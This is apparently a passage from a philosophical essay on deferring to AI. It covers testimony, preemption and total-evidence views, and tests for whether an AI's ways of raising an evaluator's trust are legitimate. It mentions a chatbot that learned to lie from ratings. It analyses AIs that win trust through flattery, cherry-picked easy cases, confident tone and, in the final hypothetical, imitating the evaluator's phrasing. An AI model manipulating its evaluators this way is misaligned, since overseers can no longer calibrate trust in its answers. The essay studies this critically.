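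Sanford Goldberg distinguishes thermometers from speakers by who is responsible for a particular piece of information. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) illustrates his view with a father, Sam, who takes his daughter's temperature. The thermometer's makers may have given an assurance that it generally works, but only Sam is responsible for concluding that her temperature is 38.2°C. When Penny tells him that the clinic is open, however, she is responsible for that particular claim.

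Freiman and Miller reply with the example of a policeman on patrol who wonders how his wife is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out laundry, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to the wife. "She's fine" comes back down the same chain. The policeman has received testimony, although everyone except the wife vouches only for passing the message on correctly. This shows that a mere relay can deliver testimony, but the chain still includes the wife, who vouches for what the message says. When a language model composes an answer that nobody has given before, there may be no person who vouches for what it says.

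Another proposed difference is that machines can't be insincere. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that when a machine prints something false, it has only broken down, because we have given it no way of trying to make us believe what it doesn't believe. Philip Nickel answered that designers can build insincerity into a machine. Freiman and Miller give the example of a call centre whose recorded voice tells all callers that they are third in line, whatever their real position, because the designers think that number will keep them waiting. The ticket-booking chatbot fits neither description, because it was working and had learned to lie from users' ratings without anyone programming it to.

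Freiman and Miller call a machine's words "quasi-testimony" if its makers designed it to produce them in a way that sufficiently resembles human testimony, and if the words conform to a norm like the one that would govern a human speaker in the same setting. An automated boarding call at an airport qualifies. They also noted that machines, unlike human speakers, followed scripts and could not easily change the subject, but this is no longer true of chatbots.

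*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) later proposed a separate category for conversational systems. An output is "AI-testimony" if it states a proposition, no other human is directly involved in producing or delivering it, and people experience it as similar to human speech. A chatbot that is wrong half the time could meet all three conditions, so putting an AI's answer in this category doesn't entitle anyone to believe it.

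Sparrow and Flenady (2025) deny in *The Testimony Gap* that machines assert anything. They start from Robert Brandom's theory that to assert something is to commit yourself to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, hasn't really made the claim. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't make such commitments because machines can't be responsible for what they do. They conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it.

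That conclusion still allows an evaluator to rely on an AI. Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. He says we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell, although the parrot has not told us so. Sparrow and Flenady likewise accept that a person with a record of sound judgment may vouch for a machine after watching it get things right over time, without a complete explanation of how it works, but they insist that this person is then responsible. An evaluator could therefore accept their whole argument and still get 90 answers right by following the AI.

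They also doubt that a language model has the concept "red", partly because ChatGPT can't stop at a red light. But driverless cars stop at red lights, and developers now connect language models to tools that act. The argument is stronger when it appeals to responsibility.

### Whether reliability is enough for authority

An evaluator who only wants correct verdicts may not care whether the AI is really telling them anything. Rico Hauswald's view in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) suits this evaluator. As Bell describes it, Hauswald starts from the things people actually defer to, and finds that some have no beliefs and some don't pass on what they have through testimony. He therefore analyses authority in a way that lets an AI count as an authority alongside humans. Its authority depends on whether it is reliably better than you on the subject.

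Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be epistemic authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. This is a fair objection if an authority is someone with a right to be believed, but it doesn't show that anyone would make fewer mistakes by ignoring the AI.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating authorities and experts as the same thing. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that an expert must understand the subject. On their account, AI systems can't be experts, though they can have a weak kind of authority in some contexts.

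The same distinction came up in an exchange in 2026. Boisseau had attacked the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that his objections fail and that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that the categories of scientific instrument and expert need not exclude each other, so AI may be both. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Scientists now use instruments that learn and that make inferences scientists used to make themselves. She thinks this blurs the boundary between instruments and agents, but she doesn't credit the systems with agency in any strong sense.

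One objection to deferring to medical AI applies even if the AI is accurate. The argument is that a doctor's authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice, which looks for causes as well as correlations. Medical AI finds statistically accurate correlations by a different method, so on this view it should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice.

How much this objection matters depends on the question. To judge whether a scan shows a tumour, a doctor can use any feature that reliably accompanies tumours. But to choose a treatment, the doctor needs to know what effect it would have. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to pneumonia patients with asthma, and as a result fewer of them die. An AI could correctly predict that these patients are at low risk, but a doctor who withdrew the extra care for that reason would be making a serious mistake. The objection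 therefore limits the questions on which medical AI could be an authority, but it doesn't rule out all of them. An evaluator has to know whether the AI's record is for predicting what happens or what would happen if someone intervened.

Bell proposes modelling an AI as if it were a human testifier, rather than redefining "testimony" or "authority" for machines, and drawing conclusions only from the similarities that matter to the question at hand. This seems sensible. An AI and a human adviser can both have track records, and an evaluator can learn from either in the same way. But the comparison fails when the question is who is accountable for a mistake.

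### What "trust me" can add

Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 answers right and adds "trust me" to all 100. The words don't help the evaluator tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Now suppose it adds them to only 60 answers, of which 58 are right, and leaves them off the other 40, of which 32 are right. An evaluator who has seen this pattern in past answers that someone else checked can be about 97% confident in an answer with the words and 80% confident in one without them.

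With the costs used earlier, 1 for a check and 20 for an uncaught error, an evaluator with no view of their own should check the 40 answers that lack the words "trust me" and accept the other 60. The checks cost 40 and the two missed errors cost 40, for a total of 80, compared with 100 for checking everything. Here "trust me" is useful evidence, like a reading on a dial, whether or not the AI means anything by it.

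If the evaluator instead takes the words as an assurance, someone has to be accountable for it. A developer who has tested the AI properly could vouch that it is right nine times out of ten on questions of this kind, and people could hold the developer to that. As with Sam's thermometer, this assurance would cover the AI's general reliability, not the particular answer the evaluator is considering. If nobody has vouched for the AI, the evaluator has no assurance to rely on.

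The evaluator is also a source for users and developers, who assume that a person has vouched for an approved answer. An evaluator who approved the answer by deferring can honestly vouch for the AI's record if they know it. But if they deferred only because the AI told them to trust it, they have no reason of their own to give when someone asks why they approved the answer. Being told to trust the AI might excuse them, but it wouldn't justify the approval.

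## Whether the AI's verdict should replace the evaluator's own reasons

Even an evaluator with good grounds for trusting the AI usually has their own reasons for favoring an answer, and philosophers disagree about what to do with them. On the preemption view, an authority's verdict should replace those reasons, while on the total evidence view, the evaluator should weigh the verdict together with them. The choice matters because the evaluator would need those reasons to notice that the AI had gone wrong.

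### Reasons that replace other reasons

*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) explains Raz's idea of a preemptive reason with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver is still aware of other reasons, such as being late or the price of a ticket, but sets them aside because of the law. Raz thought people should normally treat an authority's orders this way when following them would help people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them than judging for themselves would.

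In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. On her view, if an authority believes p, that gives me a reason to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". The reason doesn't depend on what the belief is, so if the authority believed the opposite, I would have reason to believe that instead. I may defer to someone in this way if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. I may also defer if I judge that the resulting belief is more likely to survive my later reflection. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an AI would not need a mind to qualify.

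Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks Zagzebski modelled it too closely on politics. A law can create a duty to drive on the left, but an authority on what to believe can only pass on good reasons it already has. Being the best source available isn't enough either. Keren imagines that Al is very likely to be wrong about some question and that Sue, a sophomore, is slightly less likely to be. Al would make fewer mistakes by copying Sue, but he still isn't justified in believing her, since he has no grounds for thinking she has good reasons. An AI with 55% accuracy would be in Sue's position if its evaluator's accuracy were 52%.

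Keren also gives an account of what people ask for when they say "trust me." If Trevor tells you "Trust me" and you believe him, he can't complain that you failed to consider the other evidence, whereas Esther, who only showed you some good evidence, could. Similarly, trusting a babysitter requires taking her trustworthiness as a reason not to install cameras. On this account, an AI that says "trust me" is inviting its evaluator to leave out a precaution, which is awkward because the evaluator's job is to take precautions.

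The most developed version of preemption comes from Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who sees some widgets that look red and then learns from a trustworthy colleague that a red light is shining on them. Fred's impression no longer supports the belief that the widgets are red, however vivid it is and however often he looks again. The colleague's information is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that certain evidence doesn't support the conclusion it seemed to support. Constantin and Grundmann argue that an expert's verdict undercuts a layperson's own reasons in the same way. According to Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, their view applies only to evidence from within the expert's own subject, and only if the layperson has no reason to think that the expert ignored that evidence.

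### The argument for setting one's own reasons aside

Zagzebski relied on the track-record argument that anyone who sometimes overrides a better judge at their own discretion makes more mistakes than that judge. She supported it with an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green three times in four and are right only about 62.5% of the time.

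Keren objects that Raz's original example, about whether to sell some shares, has only two options, whereas someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment. Suppose the evaluator in the running example accepts the AI's answer when the two agree and suspends judgment on the 34 disagreements. They will then hold 3 false beliefs, instead of the 10 they would hold by always accepting the AI's answer, but they will also hold 27 fewer true ones. That is better only if a false belief is more than 27/7, or about 3.9, times as bad as a true one is good. So the track-record argument depends on an assumption about how much mistakes matter, as well as on how many there are.

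Grundmann offers a different argument that doesn't count mistakes. It has two premises:

1. If a layperson takes an expert's verdict and adds evidence that the expert has already considered, the layperson's judgment will differ from the expert's.
2. When it differs for that reason, it will most likely be irrational.

Adding the evidence will therefore most likely make the layperson's judgment irrational. Lackey denies the first premise, since someone could give their own evidence a little weight and still believe what the expert believes. Hexsel replies that this works for plain belief but not for degrees of confidence, because any weight will change the confidence slightly.

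The second premise is the one that matters for an evaluator. Grundmann accepts it only if the layperson has no reason to think that they hold evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the subject, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. He thinks encounters with experts typically meet all three conditions. The running example fails the first, because the AI has not used the evaluator's view. The squared errors earlier showed that the premise does hold once the AI has taken that view into account. The argument is therefore sound for only some of an evaluator's questions.

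### Weighing the verdict with everything else

Defenders of the total evidence view include Lackey, Christoph Jäger, Katherine Dormandy and Trent Dougherty. Lackey thinks of an expert as an adviser whose word is evidence to weigh with the rest. That evidence can count for a great deal, but the view doesn't specify how much. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, cites a formal model by Bokros (2021) that sets the weight for cases where the other party has all your evidence. Your new opinion is a weighted average of the two opinions, and the weight on the other party's opinion is your probability that they are the better judge.

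Suppose the AI has heard the evaluator's dissent and is still 79% confident in its answer, while the evaluator alone would give that answer 30%. If the evaluator is 95% sure that the AI is the better judge, they should be 0.95 × 0.79 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 77%, confident in it. As the evaluator becomes more certain that the AI is the better judge, their own view gets less weight. It gets no weight, as preemption requires, only if they are completely certain, which nobody should be.

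Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, argues that preemption also gives the wrong result when people agree. Fiona's foot hurts. Irene, an intern close to becoming an expert, and Phyllis, an expert physician, independently examine the same test results, and both diagnose condition A. Leonard thinks Fiona should be at least slightly more confident in the diagnosis than if she had seen only Phyllis. But if Phyllis's verdict replaces all of Fiona's other reasons, Irene's diagnosis makes no difference. In a second version, Fiona is an apprentice who has reached the same diagnosis on her own, which puts her in the evaluator's position.

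In the running example, agreement raises the evaluator's confidence from 90% to 95%. Leonard's doctors share all their evidence, so Fiona should gain less than that, but she should still gain some confidence because two people working separately are less likely to make the same mistake. A preemptionist could answer that Phyllis has heard Irene's diagnosis and adjusted her own confidence. That would help if Phyllis had said how confident she was, but she only named a condition, just as an AI often gives only an answer.

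### Mistaken and predatory authorities

Preemptionists can accept that an authority may not know everything the hearer knows, because they don't think the authority's verdict replaces evidence the authority lacks. Leonard gives the example of a botanist who identifies a plant as poison ivy. If you know that someone has painted it to look like poison ivy, and that she doesn't know this, her verdict doesn't cancel your evidence. Evaluators will be in this position fairly often, since they may know things the AI doesn't, such as what a client said on the phone or that a file is out of date.

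Lackey's objections are harder to answer. Someone who grew up among white supremacists could conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will hold up when they reflect on them, because the group shaped the beliefs they reflect with. The more insular the group, the more easily its teachings pass this test. Lackey also imagines a pastor, trusted on moral matters, who announces that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything the listener knows about men and women, the listener has no grounds left for rejecting it.

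Zagzebski would let the listener stop regarding the pastor as an authority. Grundmann thinks this reply fails if the listener's only ground for doing so is evidence already cancelled by the pastor's word, just as Fred can't prove his colleague wrong about the lighting by looking at the widgets again. He looks for reasons outside the authority's subject, such as disagreement from other experts, a contradiction within the claim, or a conflict with another science. If a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you can reason that you would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them. These reasons let a layperson reject six of the eight absurd verdicts he considers. In the other two, the pills and the pastor, someone cut off from all other experts would have to accept the verdict. Grundmann thinks this is tolerable because rational beliefs are sometimes false.

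He also points out that many verdicts that sound absurd are true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but an average of 85% of people in the studies refused to switch. An evaluator who trusted the instinct not to switch would mark a correct answer wrong.

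Agreement among laypeople can also count as outside evidence. In Grundmann's example, a thousand people, each barely better than chance, independently reach the same sum, and their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90% of the time. Far fewer people are needed if each is more reliable. If three evaluators, each right 70% of the time and with independent errors, all reject the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time, the chance that the answer is correct falls to about 41%.

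In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey discussed authorities who abuse people's trust. One of her examples, recounted by Hexsel, is an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor says that a procedure is standard practice, and his word replaces the patient's other evidence on the matter, preemption seems to require her to believe him.

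Hexsel's first answer is that preemption applies only when the patient finds out what the doctor really believes, and a liar's words don't reveal that. Hexsel himself calls this "perhaps too easy", and it is little help to a patient who can't tell from the doctor's words alone whether he is lying. His second answer is better: the doctor would say that the procedure was standard whether or not he was assaulting her, so his saying it is no evidence either way. The patient doesn't need medical knowledge to see this, and once she sees it she can use what she does know. An evaluator can likewise ask whether an AI would have given the same reassurance even if it were false. The problem for preemptionists is that the patient has to assess the doctor's honesty for herself before she can let his word replace her reasons.

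### Believing without understanding

Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). His worry is that people want to understand things as well as be right about them, and a belief that rests only on someone's say-so is disconnected from the reasons that would explain it.

Grundmann answers that understanding can come later. The layperson first adopts the expert's verdict, then practises reasoning about the question without relying on that verdict. When this reasoning regularly leads to the expert's verdicts, the layperson has become an expert and can rely on their own understanding. Students use the answers at the back of a textbook in roughly this way. But an evaluator who practised on the AI's 100 answers until they could reproduce them all would have learned to reproduce its 10 mistakes. To become an independent judge,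 they would need some answers that didn't come from the AI.

Understanding why an answer is right also helps an evaluator see when a slightly different question needs a different answer.

### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

Lange thinks some AI systems can be authorities because they are reliably better placed than their users. He defines AI preemptionism as the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons, and says the view is especially appealing because the systems can be so accurate. In narrow fields the systems don't tire, and their outputs are more reproducible than a person's. But he thinks AI strengthens the usual objections to preemption.

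A user might object that the authority may have missed something the user knows. But Lange expects a system's statistical success to make people think it infallible, so they will assume that it has already considered their reasons when it hasn't. He also argues that a member of a corrupt community can still notice its biases and inconsistencies, whereas an automated system can shape what its users see without their knowledge. The system also shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them. A doctor who gives up their own reasoning for an opaque diagnosis gets no other reasoning in its place.

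I think the point about missing evidence is the most likely to hold up, although it concerns how people misjudge AI rather than what they should do when they judge it correctly. The other two points apply better to an image classifier than to a language model, which can express doubt and give reasons when asked. But those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, so a user could still wrongly believe they understand it.

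Lange's alternative is a rule. The user should defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but withhold or revisit that deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

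Lange claims several advantages for this. On his account, professionals have to keep using their skills so they can spot the exceptions. Human oversight is justified without any moral premise, since someone has to notice when the default fails. People who distrust a system with a poor record are also reasoning well. Lange concedes that few current systems would meet his standard, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to detect the exceptions. Narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation.

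### Testing the rule on 100 questions

Overriding the AI makes the evaluator more accurate only when the AI is more likely to be wrong than right, given everything the evaluator has noticed. Disagreement alone isn't enough, since the AI is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements (79%). The evaluator also needs a warning sign that, in these disagreements, is more than 3.9 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Lange rightly doesn't list disagreement alone as an exception.

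His fourth condition is more of a problem. The evaluator's errors are independent of the AI's, which suggests that the evaluator has considered something the AI has not. If so, the condition could hold on all 100 questions, and an evaluator who kept their own verdict each time would fall back to 70% accuracy. An evaluator who instead revisits the matter, by telling the AI what they considered and asking again, avoids this.

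The condition about domains is harder to apply than it looks, because the evaluator has to recognise which questions fall outside the AI's domain. Suppose the AI is right on 78 of 80 questions inside its domain and only 12 of 20 outside it, while the evaluator is right 70% of the time on both kinds. An evaluator who spotted all 20 outside questions and kept their own verdicts there would get 92 right overall, on average. If they spotted only 16 of them and wrongly suspected 8 of the inside questions, they would gain 1.6 correct answers on the 16 and lose 2.2 on the 8. Their total would be 89.4, slightly worse than the 90 they would get by copying the AI every time.

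A warning sign can still be useful if the evaluator responds with a check instead of an override. With the costs used before, 1 for a check and 20 for an uncaught error, the total losses are:

| Response to a suspect question | Evaluator spots all 20 | Evaluator spots 16 and wrongly suspects 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI anyway | 200 | 200 |
| Keeps own verdict | 160 | 212 |
| Checks the answer | 60 | 92 |

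An evaluator should overrule the AI only if it is probably wrong, but at these prices a check is worth making whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. A weaker judge can often tell that an answer is riskier than usual even when they can't tell that it is false. Lange's rule is therefore much more convincing as a guide to when evaluators should check than to when they should overrule.

It is difficult for the evaluator to tell whether the AI makes recurring errors without outside help. The evaluator sees 34 apparent mistakes by the AI, but 27 of them are the evaluator's own. A pattern among them may therefore come from the evaluator's misunderstandings, as it would if the questions were all versions of the Monty Hall puzzle.

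A conflicting authority is the easiest exception to notice, because the evaluator can see that two answers differ without knowing the subject. Suppose a second AI, also right 90% of the time, disagrees with the first on a yes/no question. One of them must be right, and because their records are equal, each is equally likely to be. The evaluator's own view then breaks the tie, and it will be right 70% of the time if the evaluator's errors are independent of both systems' errors. If the two AIs also err independently of each other, they disagree on 18 questions out of 100, and letting the evaluator settle those raises the number of correct answers from 90 to 93.6. Two systems with similar training would share more mistakes, so they would disagree less often and the gain would be smaller.

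### How much still separates the two views

Lange presents his rule as a total evidence view, but it has users defer unless one of a few conditions holds, which is nearly Grundmann's position. Both make exceptions for unshared evidence, dissenting experts and questions outside the authority's field. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticises qualified versions of preemption, partly because some can't explain how a layperson and an authority could rationally go on disagreeing. Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that neither adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor replacing one's own with them is a good general policy.

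The views still differ when the evaluator and the AI agree, because that agreement can be a reason to skip a check only if the evaluator's own judgment counts.

They also differ over answers that strike the evaluator as absurd. A total evidence theorist can let that impression count against the AI. Grundmann rules this out if the impression comes from the evaluator's reasoning about the subject, and he thinks such impressions are biased against experts anyway, since experts often say surprising things. One could test whether he is right about a particular evaluator. Suppose the evaluator finds 6 of the 34 disputed answers absurd, and someone else establishes that 4 of those 6 are wrong. If that pattern held, overriding the AI on answers the evaluator finds absurd would raise the evaluator's score from 90 to 92. A preemptionist could probably accept this too, because the evaluator would be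 relying on a record of past reactions and not on their reasoning about the answer.

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points out a related tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it says because it is an authority. The evaluator has to keep assessing the AI while accepting its answers. Preemption permits this in principle, since it lets people have their own reasons as long as they don't rely on them. But an evaluator who took it as permission to stop forming their own verdicts would have no record of where they disagreed with the AI, so they couldn't learn which of their doubts were worth checking.

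## Tests for legitimate ways of raising trust

The evaluator needs to trust the AI to a degree that matches its reliability, whether or not the AI's verdict should replace the evaluator's own reasons. The AI can influence that trust in many ways, from publishing its test results to complimenting the evaluator. The accuracy test and the informed-judgment test are easier to apply to influence on opinions about a subject than to influence on trust in a source, so applying them here takes some care.

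Suppose, as before, that the AI is right 90% of the time and the evaluator 70%. But this time the evaluator starts out thinking the AI is right only 60% of the time, so they keep their own verdict whenever the two disagree.

### One success or a reliable method

If the AI raises this evaluator's trust to 90%, the evaluator gets 90 verdicts right out of 100 instead of 70. Raising it to 99% has the same effect on verdicts, so the accuracy test has to cover the level of trust as well. Squared error gives a convenient measure. If a source is right with probability *r*, and an evaluator with no view of their own trusts it at level *t*, the average squared error is

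*r*(1 − *r*) + (*t* − *r*)².

The *r*(1 − *r*) term comes from the source's own mistakes. The (*t* − *r*)² term is the penalty for trusting the source too much or too little. Here the penalty is 0.09 when trust is 60%, zero when it is 90%, and about 0.008 when it is 99%.

Flattery that happens to stop at 90% gets a perfect score by this measure, but the method looks much worse when its effect on trust in other AIs is also counted. Suppose an evaluator trusts two AIs at 75%, when one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225, for each. If both flatter the evaluator until trust reaches 90%, the penalty falls to zero for the better AI but rises to 0.09 for the worse one, so the average doubles to 0.045. If both instead show the evaluator long, honest records, trust moves to about 90% for one and 60% for the other, and the penalty almost disappears.

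So the accuracy test is lenient when applied to a single act of influence and much stricter when applied to a way of influencing people. The stricter version is more useful to an evaluator, who usually can't tell in advance which kind of AI they are dealing with.

### What the informed evaluator knows

Christian Tarsney proposes a version of the informed-judgment test in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. On his account, an AI's statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse. Semi-ideal conditions are roughly those where people have the relevant information and enough time to think about it. The account concerns only the effect on people, so one can apply it without deciding what an AI intended, or whether it can intend anything.

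If "relevant information" includes the facts that settle the question, the semi-ideal evaluator already knows the answer and doesn't need a source. Whether an influence on trust was legitimate would then depend on whether the AI happened to be right. An AI that won the evaluator's deference by honestly showing its record would lead them towards the informed judgment on 90 questions and away from it on the other 10, even though it did the same thing every time. An AI that won the same deference by flattery would get the same results.

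The test makes more sense if the semi-ideal evaluator knows about the AI but not the answer to the question. They would know how often the AI is right on questions of this kind, how that rate was determined, and how the AI chose what to show them.

The amount of detail the evaluator has about the AI's reliability also needs a limit. The AI with a limited domain in the earlier example got 78 of 80 questions right inside the domain and 12 of 20 outside it. Someone who knows only the overall record would trust every answer at 90%, while someone who also knows the limits of the domain would trust answers inside it at 97.5% and those outside it at 60%. With enough detail about where the AI goes wrong, the evaluator would know that it went wrong on this question, and would again have the answer. A reasonable limit is to include only facts about the AI that people could establish without first settling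 the question at hand.

On this reading, the informed-judgment test usually gives the same result for trust as the accuracy test, since a person who knows how reliable a source is will trust it to that degree. Both tests have the same weakness, because they depend only on where trust ends up and not on how it got there. For example, flattery that moves the evaluator from 60% to 90% moves them towards the informed judgment.

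### Trust that would change if the AI did

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) define a person's trust in an AI as believing that it will keep a "contract", meaning some particular thing the person relies on it to do, and accepting the risk that it won't. They call an AI trustworthy if it can keep the contract. They call the person's trust warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the AI's ability to keep the contract would change the trust.

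Jacovi and colleagues' main example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so the interface is some evidence that the model is good. But if someone ruined the model's predictions and left the interface alone, this user would trust the model as much as before, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a trustworthy AI can receive unwarranted trust, and that nobody will be let down as long as the AI stays trustworthy.

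They also suggest an experiment:

1. Measure how much people trust the AI.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it or by replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

How much an evaluator's trust falls when the AI becomes less reliable indicates how much of that trust was warranted. Testing only whether trust falls at all would be too weak, because almost any evaluator would lose trust in an AI that started to answer in gibberish. If the AI's reliability falls from 90% to 70% and the evaluator's trust falls only from 90% to 88%, very little of that trust depends on the AI's reliability.

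Warranted trust can still be inaccurate. An AI that is right 80% of the time has about a 38% chance of getting at least 9 out of 10 test questions right. An evaluator who sees 9 correct answers and concludes that the AI is right 90% of the time has a good reason to trust it but trusts it too much. Asking more questions would fix this, whereas spending longer looking at a polished interface would not help, because the interface isn't evidence of reliability.

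### Six ways to raise trust

The table applies the tests to six methods the AI might use on the evaluator who starts at 60%. It uses the version of the informed-judgment test in which the evaluator knows about the source but not the answer.

| Method | Accuracy test | Informed-judgment test | Warranted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record on questions later settled | Passes | Passes | Passes |
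| Calibrated confidence | Passes, and separates safer answers from riskier ones | Passes | Passes while the AI stays calibrated |
| True but uncheckable "I am right 90% of the time" | Passes if the evaluator believes it | Passes if the evaluator believes it | Passes only if the AI would change the claim when it became false |
| Showcase of easy cases | Improves verdicts but can push trust too high | Can overshoot the informed level | Fails |
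| Confident tone with long explanations | Passes only if trust happens to stop near 90% | Passes only if trust happens to stop near 90% | Fails unless they vary with accuracy |
| Flattery | Passes only if trust happens to stop near 90% | Passes only if trust happens to stop near 90% | Fails |

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Plato had already raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might have: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts (including formal credentials), signs of interests or biases, and past track records. An evaluator who can't assess an answer has to rely on the same kinds of evidence.

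Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but scoring it seems to require knowing which of the expert's past answers were right, which a novice doesn't know. His solution is that a question nobody but an expert can answer now may be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2000, almost nobody could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. An evaluator can likewise score an AI's forecasts once the outcomes are known, or its repairs to a program once the program has run for a month.

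Trust based on such a record is warranted because a worse AI would have had a worse record. Jacovi and colleagues add that this evidence is sound only if the recorded answers are correct, the questions resemble those on which people will rely on the AI, circumstances have not changed much, and the score measures what people care about. A developer who updates the model every few months may violate the third condition without the evaluator noticing.

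An AI with calibrated confidence is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Calibrated confidence is more useful than a single overall accuracy figure because the evaluator can concentrate their checks on the doubtful answers. But an AI can sound modest by saying it is 80% sure without being calibrated, so the evaluator also needs a track record of its accuracy at each confidence level.

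#### Saying "I am right 90% of the time"

A true claim that the evaluator can't check, such as an AI's statement that it is 90% reliable, is harder to classify. An evaluator who believes it ends up with the right level of trust, so the claim passes the accuracy test and the informed-judgment test. But whether that trust is warranted depends on whether the AI would have said something else if its record were worse, which the evaluator can't see. An AI that reads the figure from up-to-date test results would change its claim if its reliability changed. If it instead learned to say "90%" because evaluators liked hearing it, the figure is right only by coincidence.

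*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, separates claims that conflict with their basis from claims that go beyond it. An auditor can fault a system for presenting something as verified when the basis leaves it unsettled, even if nobody has shown the claim to be false. The fault is material if correcting it would plausibly change how a user understands the task or how much they rely on the system. Under this standard, an AI with no test results to support the claim could be at fault for saying "I am right 90% of the time", even if it later turned out to be right that often. The AI could avoid this by saying where the figure comes from, which would also let someone check it.

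#### Showing only the easy cases

The AI could also pick 20 questions that it finds easy and show the evaluator that it answered all 20 correctly. A standard rule for estimating a success rate from *s* successes in *n* trials, with no prior opinion, is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An evaluator who takes the 20 questions for a fair sample would therefore estimate the AI's success rate at 21/22, or just over 95%. With the losses used earlier, of 1 for a check and 20 for an uncaught error, they would stop checking, and their loss on the next 100 questions would rise from 100 to 200. In a random sample of 20, the AI would get 18 right on average, which gives an estimate of 86%, and the evaluator would keep checking.

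The evaluator's trust is also unwarranted, since an AI that was right only 70% of the time overall might have answered the same 20 easy questions correctly. An evaluator who knew how the AI had chosen the questions would learn little except that the AI can answer easy ones.

#### Sounding like an expert

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can support its conclusion for a novice. The support is direct if the novice has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. It is indirect if the novice infers from how a speaker argues that the speaker probably knows more than their opponent, for instance because the speaker can answer all of the opponent's objections but the opponent can't answer the speaker's.

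A long explanation from a single AI often gives neither kind of support. The evaluator may not be able to follow it, and no opponent has challenged it. The evaluator can still consider the AI's fluency, but Goldman regards quickness and smoothness as poor indicators because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. He cites Scott Brewer's observation that an expert's demeanour is an especially bad guide where there is a lucrative market for demeanour. Training an AI on ratings creates such a market if raters prefer confident answers.

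According to Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation gives warranted trust only when the user understands how the model really reasoned and that reasoning matches the user's prior ideas about what good reasoning on the question looks like. A layperson may have no such ideas about a specialised task, in which case even a simple and honest explanation won't help. They may still recognise some bad reasoning, such as a model deciding what a text means by counting its commas.

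A confident tone or a long explanation can still become evidence that an AI's answer is right, as "trust me" did earlier, if checks of its past answers show that the AI uses that tone or length mainly when it is right.

Flattery fits only one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, evidence about the speaker's interests, and it counts against the speaker. Praising someone's questions is no evidence that the speaker knows the answers, but it may be a sign that the speaker wants something, so an evaluator who notices the flattery should probably trust the AI a little less. To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

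### A trick that produces the right level of trust

The hardest case for these tests is a trick that makes the evaluator's trust match the AI's reliability exactly. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, but the evaluator distrusts it out of prejudice and refuses to look at any record. The AI finds that, without lying, it can raise their trust to exactly 90% and keep it there by imitating their turns of phrase.

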